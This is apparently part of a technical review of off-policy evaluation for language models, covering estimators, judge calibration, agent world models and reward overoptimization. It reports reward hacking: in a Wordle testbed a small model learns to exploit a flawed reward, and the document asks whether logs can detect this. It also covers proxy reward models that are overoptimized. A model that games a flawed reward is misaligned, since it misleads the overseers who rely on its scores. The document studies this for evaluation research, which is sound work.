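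When the reward model had the right form, SetDR, the doubly robust estimator for unordered sets, was the most accurate, and the ordinary doubly robust estimator came second. Ordinary importance weighting did worst when each list contained all seven responses. Seven responses can appear in 5,040 orders, so 3,000 lists couldn't include every order even for a single prompt. The set-based estimators avoided this problem because they ignore order.

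The researchers then degraded the reward model by adding random noise to its features. With enough noise, the direct method became less accurate than importance weighting, while the doubly robust estimators lost less accuracy. At one fairly high noise level, the direct method was the least accurate, and SetIPS, the set-based estimator without a reward model, was the second most accurate for lists of more than four responses. As explained earlier, SetIPS is biased when a list omits some candidates, so it makes sense that it did better on longer lists.

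For a test with real text, the researchers took 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset in which a language model had ranked seven responses to each prompt. They calculated how likely two open models, Phi-3 and Llama 3, were to write each response. Phi-3 served as the logging policy, and the target policy was a mixture of the two models that shifted in steps from Phi-3 to Llama 3. For lists of more than two responses, SetIPS was the most accurate, followed by the two doubly robust estimators. Ordinary importance weighting was the least accurate at every list length.

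The direct method did well for lists of two because the best two responses to most prompts were about equally good. Whichever response a policy put first had about a 50% chance of being the favorite, so a constant guess of 0.5 would also have been accurate, and the importance weights only added noise. An evaluator couldn't use such a guess to tell which of two models is better.

The Nectar test is also easier than evaluating a deployed model because the evaluator knows all seven candidate responses in advance, whereas a deployed model can write a response that the evaluator has not listed. Other models wrote the seven candidates, and Phi-3 and Llama 3 only supplied probabilities for them.

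### When the reward model overrates rare responses

Schweisthal and colleagues designed a simulation in which best-of-N selects bad responses when N is large. Sixteen ordinary responses, with success rates of 55% to 85%, made up 96% of the logging policy's output, and eight rare responses, with success rates of 5% to 25%, made up the rest. The score used for selection overrated the rare responses by 0.65, so the two highest-scoring responses were both bad. A separate reward model, used for evaluation, overrated the rare responses by 0.4.

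Under these settings, best-of-256 returns a rare response 92% of the time. It succeeds 29% of the time, compared with 68% for a single draw. The direct method should therefore overestimate the value of best-of-256 by 0.92 × 0.4, or 0.37, which matches the measured bias. The table shows the results of 300 runs with 4,096 records each.

| Estimator | N | Absolute bias | Width of 95% interval | Interval coverage |
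|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 8 | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| Importance weighting | 8 | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| Doubly robust | 8 | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| Direct method | 256 | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| Importance weighting | 256 | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| Doubly robust | 256 | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

The doubly robust intervals were valid, within the margin of error, but wide. For best-of-256, a typical interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.52, which is enough to conclude that best-of-256 is worse than a single draw, but not to tell by how much. It was also wider than the importance-weighted interval. The reward model's error on the rare responses was larger than their true reward, so including the model added noise, as in the three-response example.

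The next test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three models: Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen3.5 (4 billion). The researchers stored 512 responses to every problem and checked them all, so they could calculate the accuracy of best-of-N for each N. In each run, the estimators used a correctness label for one randomly chosen response to each of 3,973 problems.

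Two open reward models, OASST and Skywork, were each used to choose the responses. With OASST, Gemma, Llama and Qwen all showed the overoptimization described earlier. At N = 256, Gemma was still 4.2 percentage points more accurate than with a single draw, but Llama was 0.5 points less accurate and Qwen 1.5 points less. Qwen was most accurate at N = 1. With Skywork, best-of-256 improved accuracy by 23.7 points for Gemma, 15.9 for Llama and 3.1 for Qwen.

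The direct method had favorable conditions in this test. Its reward model predicted correctness from the same score that was used to choose the responses, and the researchers had fitted it on 3,500 other problems. Yet from N = 4 upwards, the direct method's intervals never contained the true accuracy. Selection probably explains part of this. If a response with a middling score is the best of 256, the problem is probably hard, because on an easy problem another response would have scored higher. The chosen response is therefore less likely to be correct than a random response with the same score. This would make the direct estimate too high, as it was in five of the six setups at N = 256.

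The other estimators also performed poorly at N = 256. The doubly robust intervals contained the true accuracy in only 75% to 90% of runs, depending on the setup. The importance-weighted intervals did so in 92% to 95%, but they were 0.63 to 0.74 wide for an accuracy that must lie between 0 and 1. In all six setups, the direct method had the smallest root-mean-square error, at 0.013 to 0.097, compared with 0.040 to 0.102 for the doubly robust estimator. Someone who wants only a best guess might therefore prefer the direct method, even though its stated uncertainty is badly wrong.

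The intervals failed because the weights left too few effective observations for the normal approximation to be reliable. At N = 256, the 3,973 problems had an effective sample size of about 25, close to the 31 that the earlier formula gives for exact weights. At N = 512, the effective sample size was about 10, and only 0.5% of the problems had nonzero weight.

### Choosing N without doing harm

Schweisthal and colleagues also tested rules for choosing N from a list of values up to 256. They counted a choice as harmful if, on 1,319 other problems, it made the model less accurate than a single draw. No rule did harm with Skywork, or with OASST and Gemma. The remaining two setups, both with OASST, were harder. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended in a harmful choice, with the average change in accuracy in brackets.

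| Rule | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always use N = 256 | 100% (−0.51 points) | 100% (−1.50) |
| Highest direct estimate | 0% (+0.33) | 100% (−0.28) |
| Highest importance-weighted estimate | 44% (−0.03) | 77% (−0.84) |
| Highest doubly robust estimate | 53% (−0.09) | 73% (−0.82) |
| Highest lower bound, importance weighting | 0% (+0.01) | 1% (0.00) |
| Highest lower bound, doubly robust | 12% (−0.05) | 14% (−0.19) |

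The no-harm theorem limits the harm rate to 5% in large samples. The doubly robust rule exceeded that limit, probably because its intervals were too narrow at large N. Adding N = 512 to the list raised its harm rates to 24% and 33%. But the losses were small, and some may be due to differences between the problems used to choose N and those used to measure harm.

Importance weighting did almost no harm because its wide intervals rarely justified a change, but they also made it too cautious when best-of-N worked. With Skywork and Qwen, always using N = 256 gained 3.1 points. Deciding with the importance-weighted lower bound gained only 0.4 points, and deciding with the doubly robust one gained 2.2.

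The direct method did well with Llama, which shows that a biased estimator can still choose well. In the simulation, however, its choices depended on how much the reward model overrated the rare responses. When the reward model overrated them by 0.4, the direct estimate for best-of-256 was about 0.66, below the 0.69 for a single draw, so the method avoided best-of-256. When it overrated them by 0.6, the estimate rose to about 0.84, and the method made a harmful choice in every run.

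### Agents that act many times

A language-model agent takes a series of actions, such as searching a website, opening a product page and buying something. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests estimators on four benchmarks: answering questions by searching (HotpotQA), doing science tasks in a text-based world (ScienceWorld), doing household chores (ALFWorld) and shopping online (WebShop). The logs contained 256 to 744 episodes per setup, all from models other than the one under evaluation.

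The researchers made five versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They measured each version's performance by running it for 64 to 128 episodes, so the "true" values are noisy. In ScienceWorld, the five reported values correspond to 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 successes in 64 episodes.

Importance weighting failed. With half of the actions random, the ratios for whole episodes spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, depending on the benchmark. One doubly robust estimate reached about $6\times10^{20}$ for a score that can't exceed 1. However, the weights were not exact, because the logging models always chose their most likely output and the researchers used the models' token probabilities in place of the true action probabilities. The experiment therefore doesn't show how exact weights would perform on logs from a policy that varies its actions.

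The researchers judged each estimator by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if it ranks the policies correctly and −1 if it reverses the order. By this measure, fitted Q-evaluation at first looked excellent. The agents don't report a probability for every possible action, so the researchers assumed that an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. For a version with a share $\varepsilon$ of random actions, the estimated value of a situation $s$ is then

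$$(1-\varepsilon)\max_a Q(s,a)+\varepsilon\,\text{mean}_a\,Q(s,a).$$

The maximum is never below the mean, so this estimate falls as $\varepsilon$ rises, even if the network $Q$ has learned nothing. True performance also fell with more random actions, so fitted Q-evaluation had a rank correlation of about 0.9 in every setup. Training a separate network for each $\varepsilon$ removed the built-in decline, and the average correlation dropped to 0.10.

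Their own method uses a world model, which learns from the logs how the environment responds to actions. It represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of 64 numbers. The agent receives this list through an adapter and chooses an action. The world model then generates the next observation, and another component predicts the reward. The method needs no importance weights, and its rank correlation averaged 0.82 over six setups. The best alternative, self-normalized importance weighting, averaged 0.48. The weighting method matched or beat the world model in three setups, but the researchers attribute its high correlations to rounding errors in extremely small weights.

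The figure of 0.82 is weak evidence that the world model works. In five of the six setups, it ranks only five versions of one agent, and a random ranking of five items scores 0.9 or higher one time in 24. For one ALFWorld setup, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. On the published values, ranking the versions by their share of random actions, without using the logs, scores about 0.95 on average in these five setups, and the world model doesn't score higher in any of them. The sixth setup combined two agents, but their versions also differed in how often they acted at random. The experiments therefore don't show that the method can tell two competent agents apart.

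The estimates were also far from the true values. In one ALFWorld setup, the success rate fell from 15% with no random actions to zero with only random actions, while the estimate fell only from 0.55 to 0.54. Training repeated each successful episode five times, which may explain part of the overestimate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rank correlation doesn't test whether the estimates are accurate.

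The theory behind the method is also flawed. The world model gives more weight to observations after which the agent's later actions are likely. The researchers argue that this reproduces the target policy's behavior exactly if the model of the logs is perfect, but they multiply the logged probabilities by the target policy's without dividing by the logging policy's. If the logging policy picks the first of two actions 90% of the time and the target policy picks each half the time, their formula still gives the first action a probability of 90%. Moreover, in a real shop the next page depends on what the agent clicked, not on what it will do afterwards.

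### Policies that exploit a flawed reward

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (LessWrong, August 2026) describes a problem small enough that importance weights can be calculated exactly. In Wordle, a player tries to guess a secret word, and after each guess the game marks letters in the right place green and letters that belong elsewhere in the word yellow. The author trained several versions of the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 to play with a list of 156 words.

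The author's flawed reward was higher for yellow letters than for green ones, although it correlated with good play. True performance was a score for solving the puzzle quickly. A competent policy produced 2,000 logged games, with 15% of its guesses chosen at random so that every word had some chance of appearing. The author used self-normalized importance weighting to estimate each target policy's average flawed reward, then ran the policies to check the estimates.

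| Target policy | Measured flawed reward | Estimate | Effective sample size, as a share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the logging policy | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397 | 64% |
| Trained on a flawed reward but did not exploit it | 0.382 | 0.396 | 48% |
| Worse player | 0.355 | 0.365 | 12% |
| Better, honest player | 0.492 | 0.492 | 3% |
| Mild exploiter | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0% |
| Exploiter that still solves most games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0% |
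| Severe exploiter | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0% |

The author had decided in advance to distrust any estimate with an effective sample size below 5%. Above that threshold, the errors were about 0.01. Below it, two estimates were correct to three decimal places and one was off by 0.12. An estimate with a tiny effective sample size can therefore be accurate, but the evaluator has little reason to trust it. For the severe exploiter, the estimator gave 0.525 with self-normalization and 0.250 without it, and such a disagreement is a useful warning.

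A low effective sample size doesn't show that a policy is exploiting the reward either. The better, honest player also fell below the threshold, while the worse player passed. Another policy, trained much like the exploiters, had an effective sample size of 0% even though its true performance was about the same as before. In a comparison between one exploiter and a harmless policy whose weights had a similar variance, none of six statistics met a criterion, set in advance, for detecting exploitation rather than mere distance from the logs.

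The severe exploiter earned a flawed reward of about 0.52 and solved only 12.5% of its games, while the logging policy earned 0.40 and solved 58%. Even a perfect estimate of the flawed reward would therefore have favored the exploiter. Importance weighting corrects for the change of policy but can't correct an error in the reward that people recorded.

These results come from one random seed, one very small model and one flawed reward. The exploiters were also artificial. Seven attempts to produce one by reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the model to imitate a scripted player that pursued yellow letters. A policy that learned to exploit the reward gradually might stay closer to the logs. Single runs can also mislead. One apparent exploiter's true score fell by 0.051 in the first test, but changed by only −0.002 and +0.002 when the author repeated the training and used a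 more precise test.

### Data coverage and structure

The weighted estimates in these studies were reliable only when the logs contained enough examples of the target policy's behavior. The studies differ in how much the structure of the problem limits the importance weights.

| Setting | What limits the weights | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked lists of all seven responses | The favorite doesn't depend on the order of the list | 1 |
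| Best-of-N | The target policy chooses among the logging model's own responses | N, for responses of any length |
| Wordle | The logging policy guesses at random 15% of the time | About 1,000 per guess, or $10^{18}$ over six guesses |
| Agents | Nothing | No useful limit |

Best-of-N is the clearest case in which the problem's structure makes an otherwise unreliable estimate usable. On GSM8K, the doubly robust intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time for most values of N. In Wordle, the model chose from only 156 words and every probability was known, but the importance ratios still multiplied from guess to guess.

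These structures also restrict which policies one can evaluate. The best-of-N weights don't apply to a model after further training, and the set-based weights all equal 1 only if people rank every candidate. Random actions help with any target policy, but developers have to add them while collecting the log, and users have to put up with the results.

Even when the weights are bounded, off-policy evaluation can require many more judgments than testing the policy directly. At N = 256, an effective sample size of 1,000 would require about 128,000 logged judgments. Developers could get similar precision by running best-of-256 on 1,000 prompts and having people judge the chosen responses.

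## Tests against the ratings of people and of stronger models

When nobody can compute the true value of a response, researchers can treat ratings from people or a stronger model as the standard and test how well a cheaper method predicts them. Such a test can't reveal errors in those ratings.

### Calibrating a cheap judge

Landesberg and Narayan ran a large test of this kind on language models. Their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, draws fresh responses from the new policy and scores all of them with a cheap model, the judge. It is the direct method plus a calibration step that converts the judge's scores to the scale of the costly labels.

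Calibration uses isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing function of the judge's score that best fits a small set of labels. Suppose that equal numbers of responses have judge scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, with average labels of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The middle two labels are out of order, so the regression replaces both with their average, 0.65. The fitted values have the same average as the labels. A second version first combines the judge's score with the response's length, to offset judges' preference for longer answers, and then applies the regression.

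Let $S_i$ be the judge's score of response $i$, $f$ the fitted function, $L$ the set of labeled responses and $Y_i$ their labels. The estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(S_i)+\frac1{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}\big(Y_i-f^{(-i)}(S_i)\big),$$

where $f^{(-i)}$ is a version of the function fitted without response $i$. The second term corrects the average error of the calibration on the labeled responses. No importance weights are necessary. But in the main benchmark, the labels used for calibration were for the logging policy's responses, so this term can't correct errors that occur only on the new policy's responses.

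Landesberg and Narayan compute confidence intervals by resampling the prompts 2,000 times and refitting the calibration each time, because a small set of labels leaves the calibration uncertain. With 5% of responses labeled, standard errors that treat the calibration as exact were one-ninth of the actual spread of the errors. Intervals based on those standard errors contained the true value only 22% of the time, compared with 95% for the resampling method.

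### Whether the calibration carries over

A calibration fitted to one policy can fail on another even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose that a judge recognizes 70% of wins and 70% of losses, and that the old policy wins half its comparisons. The old policy then wins 70% of the comparisons where the judge predicts a win and 30% of those where it predicts a loss. Suppose that a new policy wins 80% of its comparisons. The judge predicts a win in 62% of them, so the calibrated estimate of the new policy's win rate is 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 ≈ 0.55, which the calibration has pulled away from the true 0.80 towards the old policy's 0.50.

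Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect on preference data in which one side won 51% of comparisons. The estimate was 0.14 too low when they calibrated on data with a 30% win rate and 0.14 too high when the win rate was 70%.

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, avoids this problem. It uses the share of predicted wins $\hat p$, the share of true wins that the judge recognizes $q_1$, and the share of true losses that it recognizes $q_0$:

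$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.62 + 0.7 − 1)/0.4 = 0.80. Dividing by 0.4 makes the estimate noisier, because it multiplies any error in $\hat p$ by 2.5. When the calibration and test data had matching win rates, Landesberg and Narayan's intervals were about ±0.015, compared with ±0.14 for the older correction. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both policies.

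Landesberg and Narayan check whether a calibration carries over to each new policy by collecting 50 to 200 costly labels for it and testing, as described earlier, whether the average of $Y-f(S)$ is zero. If the policy fails, developers should recalibrate with labels for that policy or refuse to report a value for it. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a test with so few labels can miss an error that matters. The test also checks only the average, so a calibration that overrates one kind of response and underrates another could still pass.

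### The benchmark

The main benchmark used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The other four policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and a model instructed to confuse and mislead users. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. The standard was the scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

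The tests covered 13 estimators, with five sample sizes, five shares of labeled responses and 50 random seeds. The table shows averages over these settings. The errors and interval coverage exclude the deliberately bad policy, but the ordering includes it.

| Estimator | Pairs of policies ordered correctly | Root-mean-square error | Typical 95% interval | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
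| Raw judge scores on fresh responses | 91% | 0.083 | ±0.008 | 0% |
| Calibrated scores on fresh responses, with length | 94% | 0.026 | ±0.015 | 86% |
| Self-normalized importance weighting | 38% | 0.160 | ±0.36 | 98% |
| Stabilized importance weighting | 47% | 0.025 | ±0.19 | 99% |
| Doubly robust, with stabilized weights and length | 94% | 0.026 | ±0.046 | 99% |

The intervals on raw judge scores never contained the true value. They allowed for an error of about 0.008, but the judge was typically off by ten times as much. Resampling raised the coverage of the calibrated intervals to about 95%, but the calibrated intervals in the table were computed with a simpler method.

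Calibration improved the estimated values much more than the ordering, since raw scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly. The 94% figure also partly reflects easy comparisons, because four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad policy. An estimator that recognized only that policy and guessed on the other six pairs would get 70% right on average.

The weighting intervals contained the truth because they were too wide to rank anything.

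To reduce variance, stabilized weighting replaces each importance weight with a value that depends only on the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size from below 1% to between 82% and 95% for the three policies that differed from the logging policy. When weights are this close to equal, every estimate is close to the logging policy's value. That value is a good estimate for policies of similar quality, but it doesn't show which of them is better. This explains how the method could have a small error and still order pairs no better than chance.

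Some of the failure came from inaccurate probabilities. The copy of the logging policy should have had weights of exactly 1 and an effective sample size of 100%, but its effective sample size before stabilization was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan obtained the probabilities from a commercial service and suspect that it computed them inconsistently. For the larger Llama model, the weights spanned 130 orders of magnitude. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of inaccurate probabilities and poor data coverage.

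The copy, the larger model and the model with a different prompt all passed the carry-over test. The deliberately bad policy failed because the calibrated scores overrated it by 0.31 on average. The paper gives this policy's corrected value as 0.48, but the uncorrected estimate would then have been 0.79, higher than the roughly 0.75 of the other policies. The method nearly always ranked the policies correctly in large samples, so 0.48 is more likely the uncorrected estimate, which would make the true value about 0.17.

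### Cost and limits

With about 5,000 prompts and 250 labels, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at one fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything. That cost excludes the carry-over tests. Collecting 200 labels for each of the four other policies would raise it to about one ninth.

Landesberg and Narayan also derive how to divide a budget between $m$ costly labels and $n$ cheap scores. If the variance of the estimate is $\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2/n+\sigma_{\text{cal}}^2/m$, and a score and a label cost $c_S$ and $c_Y$, the best ratio is

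$$\frac mn=\sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{cal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}}.$$

In their benchmark with 1,000 prompts, this formula recommends labeling about 17% of responses, far more than the 5% in their cheapest setting.

This benchmark used GPT-5, rather than people, as the standard. OpenAI made both GPT-5 and the judge, and both received the same instructions, so they may share preferences that people don't have. The benchmark also had only five policies, none of them trained to score well with the judge.

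The recommended cut-off of 0.70 for data coverage also has a narrow basis. Landesberg and Narayan chose it for logs of about 5,000 records and differences of about 0.02. In their benchmark, the copy of the logging policy had coverage of 0.80 and the next highest was 0.49, so any cut-off between those figures would have sorted the policies the same way.

A smaller test on programming problems had an objective standard, whether the code passed its unit tests. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and two of the four new policies failed the carry-over test. One was GPT-4o mini itself, for which the calibrated scores were 0.065 too high, and the other was a policy that wrote bugs on purpose. For the remaining two, calibration with 974 labels reduced the error from 0.048 to 0.008. But their pass rates were 87.2% and 87.4%, and the logging policy's was 87.4%, so using the logging policy's pass rate as the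 estimate for both would have given an even smaller error without the judge.

### Calibration with human labels

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, confirm that intervals on raw judge scores are unreliable when human ratings are the standard. They compared 33 setups of automatic judges, from six model families, on 4,501 test ratings. The ratings came from workers who judged AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits.

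Every judge's average score differed from the workers' average by more than chance could explain. Of the 33 judges, 29 scored too low and four too high, with a median error of −1.18 points. Workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. An interval that allows only for sampling noise would therefore usually be centered on the wrong value.

Isotonic calibration reduced the average error to at most 0.003 points, but when Lyu and Thompson counted calibrated scores of 7 or more as acceptable, the acceptance rate was typically still wrong by 10.7 percentage points. Calibration pulls uncertain scores towards the average, so too few of them reach 7. Directly calibrating the probability of acceptance reduced this error to at most 0.1 percentage points. But a constant guess fitted to the workers' labels did about as well, so removing the average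 error doesn't show that a judge contributes useful information.

They also tested intervals that combine judge scores with a limited number of human labels. These contained the true value 92% to 98% of the time, but they were wider than intervals from the human labels alone. The calibrated judges explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. With an explained share of $R^2$, the judge can reduce the standard error by at most

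$$1-\sqrt{1-R^2},$$

which is 4.3% here. Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variance is disagreement between workers rather than a failing of the judges.

A better judge reduces the number of human labels needed. *R-Judge* is a benchmark in which people labeled records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Using 100 of these labels, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that intervals based on the judge alone contained the true value far too rarely. Corrected intervals had the right coverage and were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals based on the labels alone, which is equivalent to having roughly 40% to 55% more labels. By the formula above, this reduction requires a judge that explains about a third of the variance in the labels.

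The savings are also limited. Lyu and Thompson cite a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more accurate than the model under evaluation can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Landesberg and Narayan's fourteenfold saving doesn't contradict this, because they compared the cost of ordering policies correctly, not the cost of equally precise estimates.

Simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) show that if a judge is equally accurate on good and bad responses, its raw average is unbiased when half the responses are good, and the bias grows as that share moves away from 50%. Corrected intervals stayed close to their intended coverage throughout. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from more efficient corrections.

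These studies don't settle whether a calibration carries over to a new policy. Lyu and Thompson, for instance, tested on held-out tasks and workers, but the same models wrote the responses in the training and test data. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes having people label a random sample of each agent's episodes, with known selection probabilities. If the human labels are valid, the estimate is unbiased however the judge's errors change. The paper's main results use partly synthetic data.

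### Conversations with people

Fresh responses are less useful for evaluating a conversation, because someone has to reply to each of them. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, instead estimated how people would rate a dialogue system from their rated conversations with other systems. Their method, ENIGMA, weights each logged turn by

$$\zeta(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

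where $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the system's reply, and $d^\pi$ and $d^D$ are the frequencies of that pair under the target policy and in the log. The estimate is a self-normalized average of the ratings with these weights.

Distribution correction estimation (DICE) learns the ratio from the log and from replies that the target system would have given. It doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities. Jiang and colleagues pad short conversations with dummy turns so that all have the same length, and process them with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

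Enormous weights are still a problem. Because $s$ contains the whole conversation so far, the exact ratio at the last turn is the importance weight of the entire conversation. The method can be stable only because the network approximates the ratio and gives similar conversations similar weights. The paper's theorem justifies the dummy turns but not this approximation.

In the first experiment, 20 people each held five conversations with each of 24 systems that sold airline tickets. The researchers estimated each system's average score from the other 23 systems' logs. The second experiment used existing ratings of 29 chit-chat systems on ten measures of quality. For comparison, the researchers tried self-play, in which a system talks to a simulated customer or to a copy of itself. The table gives each method's average correlation with the human scores.

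| Test | ENIGMA | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 ticket sellers | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Better ticket sellers only | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 29 chit-chat systems | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Chit-chat, with 10% of the logs | 0.73 | not reported |
| Chit-chat, without logs from similar systems | 0.65 | 0.36 |

ENIGMA can't have achieved these correlations by estimating each system's score as the average of the other systems' scores. That average is lowest for the best system, so its correlation with the true scores would be −1.

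The last row is the most relevant to evaluating a policy unlike those that produced the logs. The researchers had deliberately used logs from systems similar to the target, and the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.65 when they removed the logs of the most similar systems. Jiang and colleagues point to the same weakness in an earlier study by Lowe and colleagues, whose automatic scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.37 when the logs included the target system and 0.13 when they didn't. Conversation length alone had a correlation of 0.27. As in the tests on agents, the correlations don't measure how accurate the estimated values are.

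### Ratings in medicine and tutoring

A patient or student may give only one rating after hundreds of automated decisions. Gao and colleagues try to divide this rating among the individual steps before applying a standard estimator. A neural network reads the whole episode and assigns a reward $\hat r_t$ to each step so that the discounted total matches the final rating $G$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\hat r_t\approx G.$$

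Many different assignments of rewards to steps would add up to the episode's rating. A second model therefore finds similar moments in other episodes, and a penalty pushes each step's reward towards $(1-\gamma)$ times those episodes' ratings. Equal rewards of that size would add up to about the right total in a long episode, but to only 11% of the rating in a short one with 12 steps and $\gamma=0.99$. In short episodes, the penalty therefore conflicts with the requirement that the rewards add up to the rating.

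Gao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, importance weighting has lower variance with true per-step rewards than with a single final rating. The proof doesn't cover the per-step rewards that their network reconstructs. Weighting each reward only for the actions so far gives an unbiased estimate if the reward depends only on what has happened so far. The network also uses later steps and the final rating, so its rewards don't meet this condition. If it assigned the whole rating to the first step, for example, the weights would correct only for the first action.

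The researchers tested the method on four people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in their brains. Every two seconds, a policy adjusted the strength of the electrical stimulation. Half of the final score came from the patient's rating of the session, and the rest from hand speed and tremor. For each patient, the researchers estimated the scores of six policies and compared the estimates with average scores from more than 100 minutes of clinical testing per policy.

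The second test used a tutoring system for a university statistics course. For each of 12 problems, the system chose whether students worked alone, received hints or saw the solution. The outcome was the improvement between two exams. The logs covered 1,148 students over four years, and another 140 students in the fifth year tested four new policies.

The table compares the estimator's average absolute error when it places the whole rating on the last step with its error when it uses the reconstructed rewards. The neurostimulation figures are averages over the four patients. The errors appear to be rescaled, so they are useful mainly for comparing methods.

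| Estimator | Neurostimulation: last step | Neurostimulation: reconstructed | Tutoring: last step | Tutoring: reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Doubly robust | 1.12 | 0.21 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| DICE | 2.28 | 0.89 | 2.33 | 1.01 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

Reconstruction reduced every average error in the table, but it did not reduce the error for every patient. For one patient, it nearly doubled the error of DICE, from 0.45 to 0.87. Another baseline used the system's own reward at each step and added the remaining difference from the human rating at the end. In the tutoring test, this baseline came closer to the new method, with errors of 0.70 for importance weighting and 0.74 for fitted Q-evaluation.

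The smaller errors didn't lead to better choices of policy. In the neurostimulation test, the policy with the highest importance-weighted estimate scored 4% to 5% below the best one, with or without reconstruction. Better choices would have gained little, because clinicians had already screened out poor policies. For one patient, five of the six policies scored within 5% of each other.

In the tutoring test, the policy chosen without reconstruction had an outcome 36% below the best, and the policy chosen with reconstruction had an outcome 41% below it. The difference is well within the margin of error. Reconstruction raised the rank correlation for importance weighting from 0.4 to 0.8, but a random ranking of four policies scores 0.8 or higher one time in six.

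The standard was noisy, since each tutoring policy had only about 35 students. The reported margins don't include this uncertainty, because they come from three runs of the algorithm on the same students with different random seeds.

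## What happens to policies trained against a reward model

A reward model is least reliable for evaluating a policy that was trained against it. Measuring its error requires accurate estimates of the true reward at many points during training. Human labels would be expensive, so researchers have used a second, larger reward model instead.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty.

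With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. Gold scores on single prompts were more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

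### The two curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the optimization method and the proxy. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the peak.

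| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is back to zero | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

In one caption, Gao and colleagues give $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

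The KL divergence of best-of-N is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at one standard deviation of the gold score, at a KL divergence of 4, or about best-of-147. It would fall back to zero at a KL divergence of 16, or about best-of-24-million.

Random errors in the scores alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true reward rises by a fixed fraction of every increase in the score, so noise shrinks the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra length has stopped helping.

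### Stopping at a chosen distance

Developers can estimate the KL divergence from the probabilities that the two policies give to sampled responses, without any human labels. It rises steadily during PPO training, so they can stop at a limit set in advance. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes such a limit as the consensus recipe against overoptimization. The limit is set at the distance where a fitted curve peaks.

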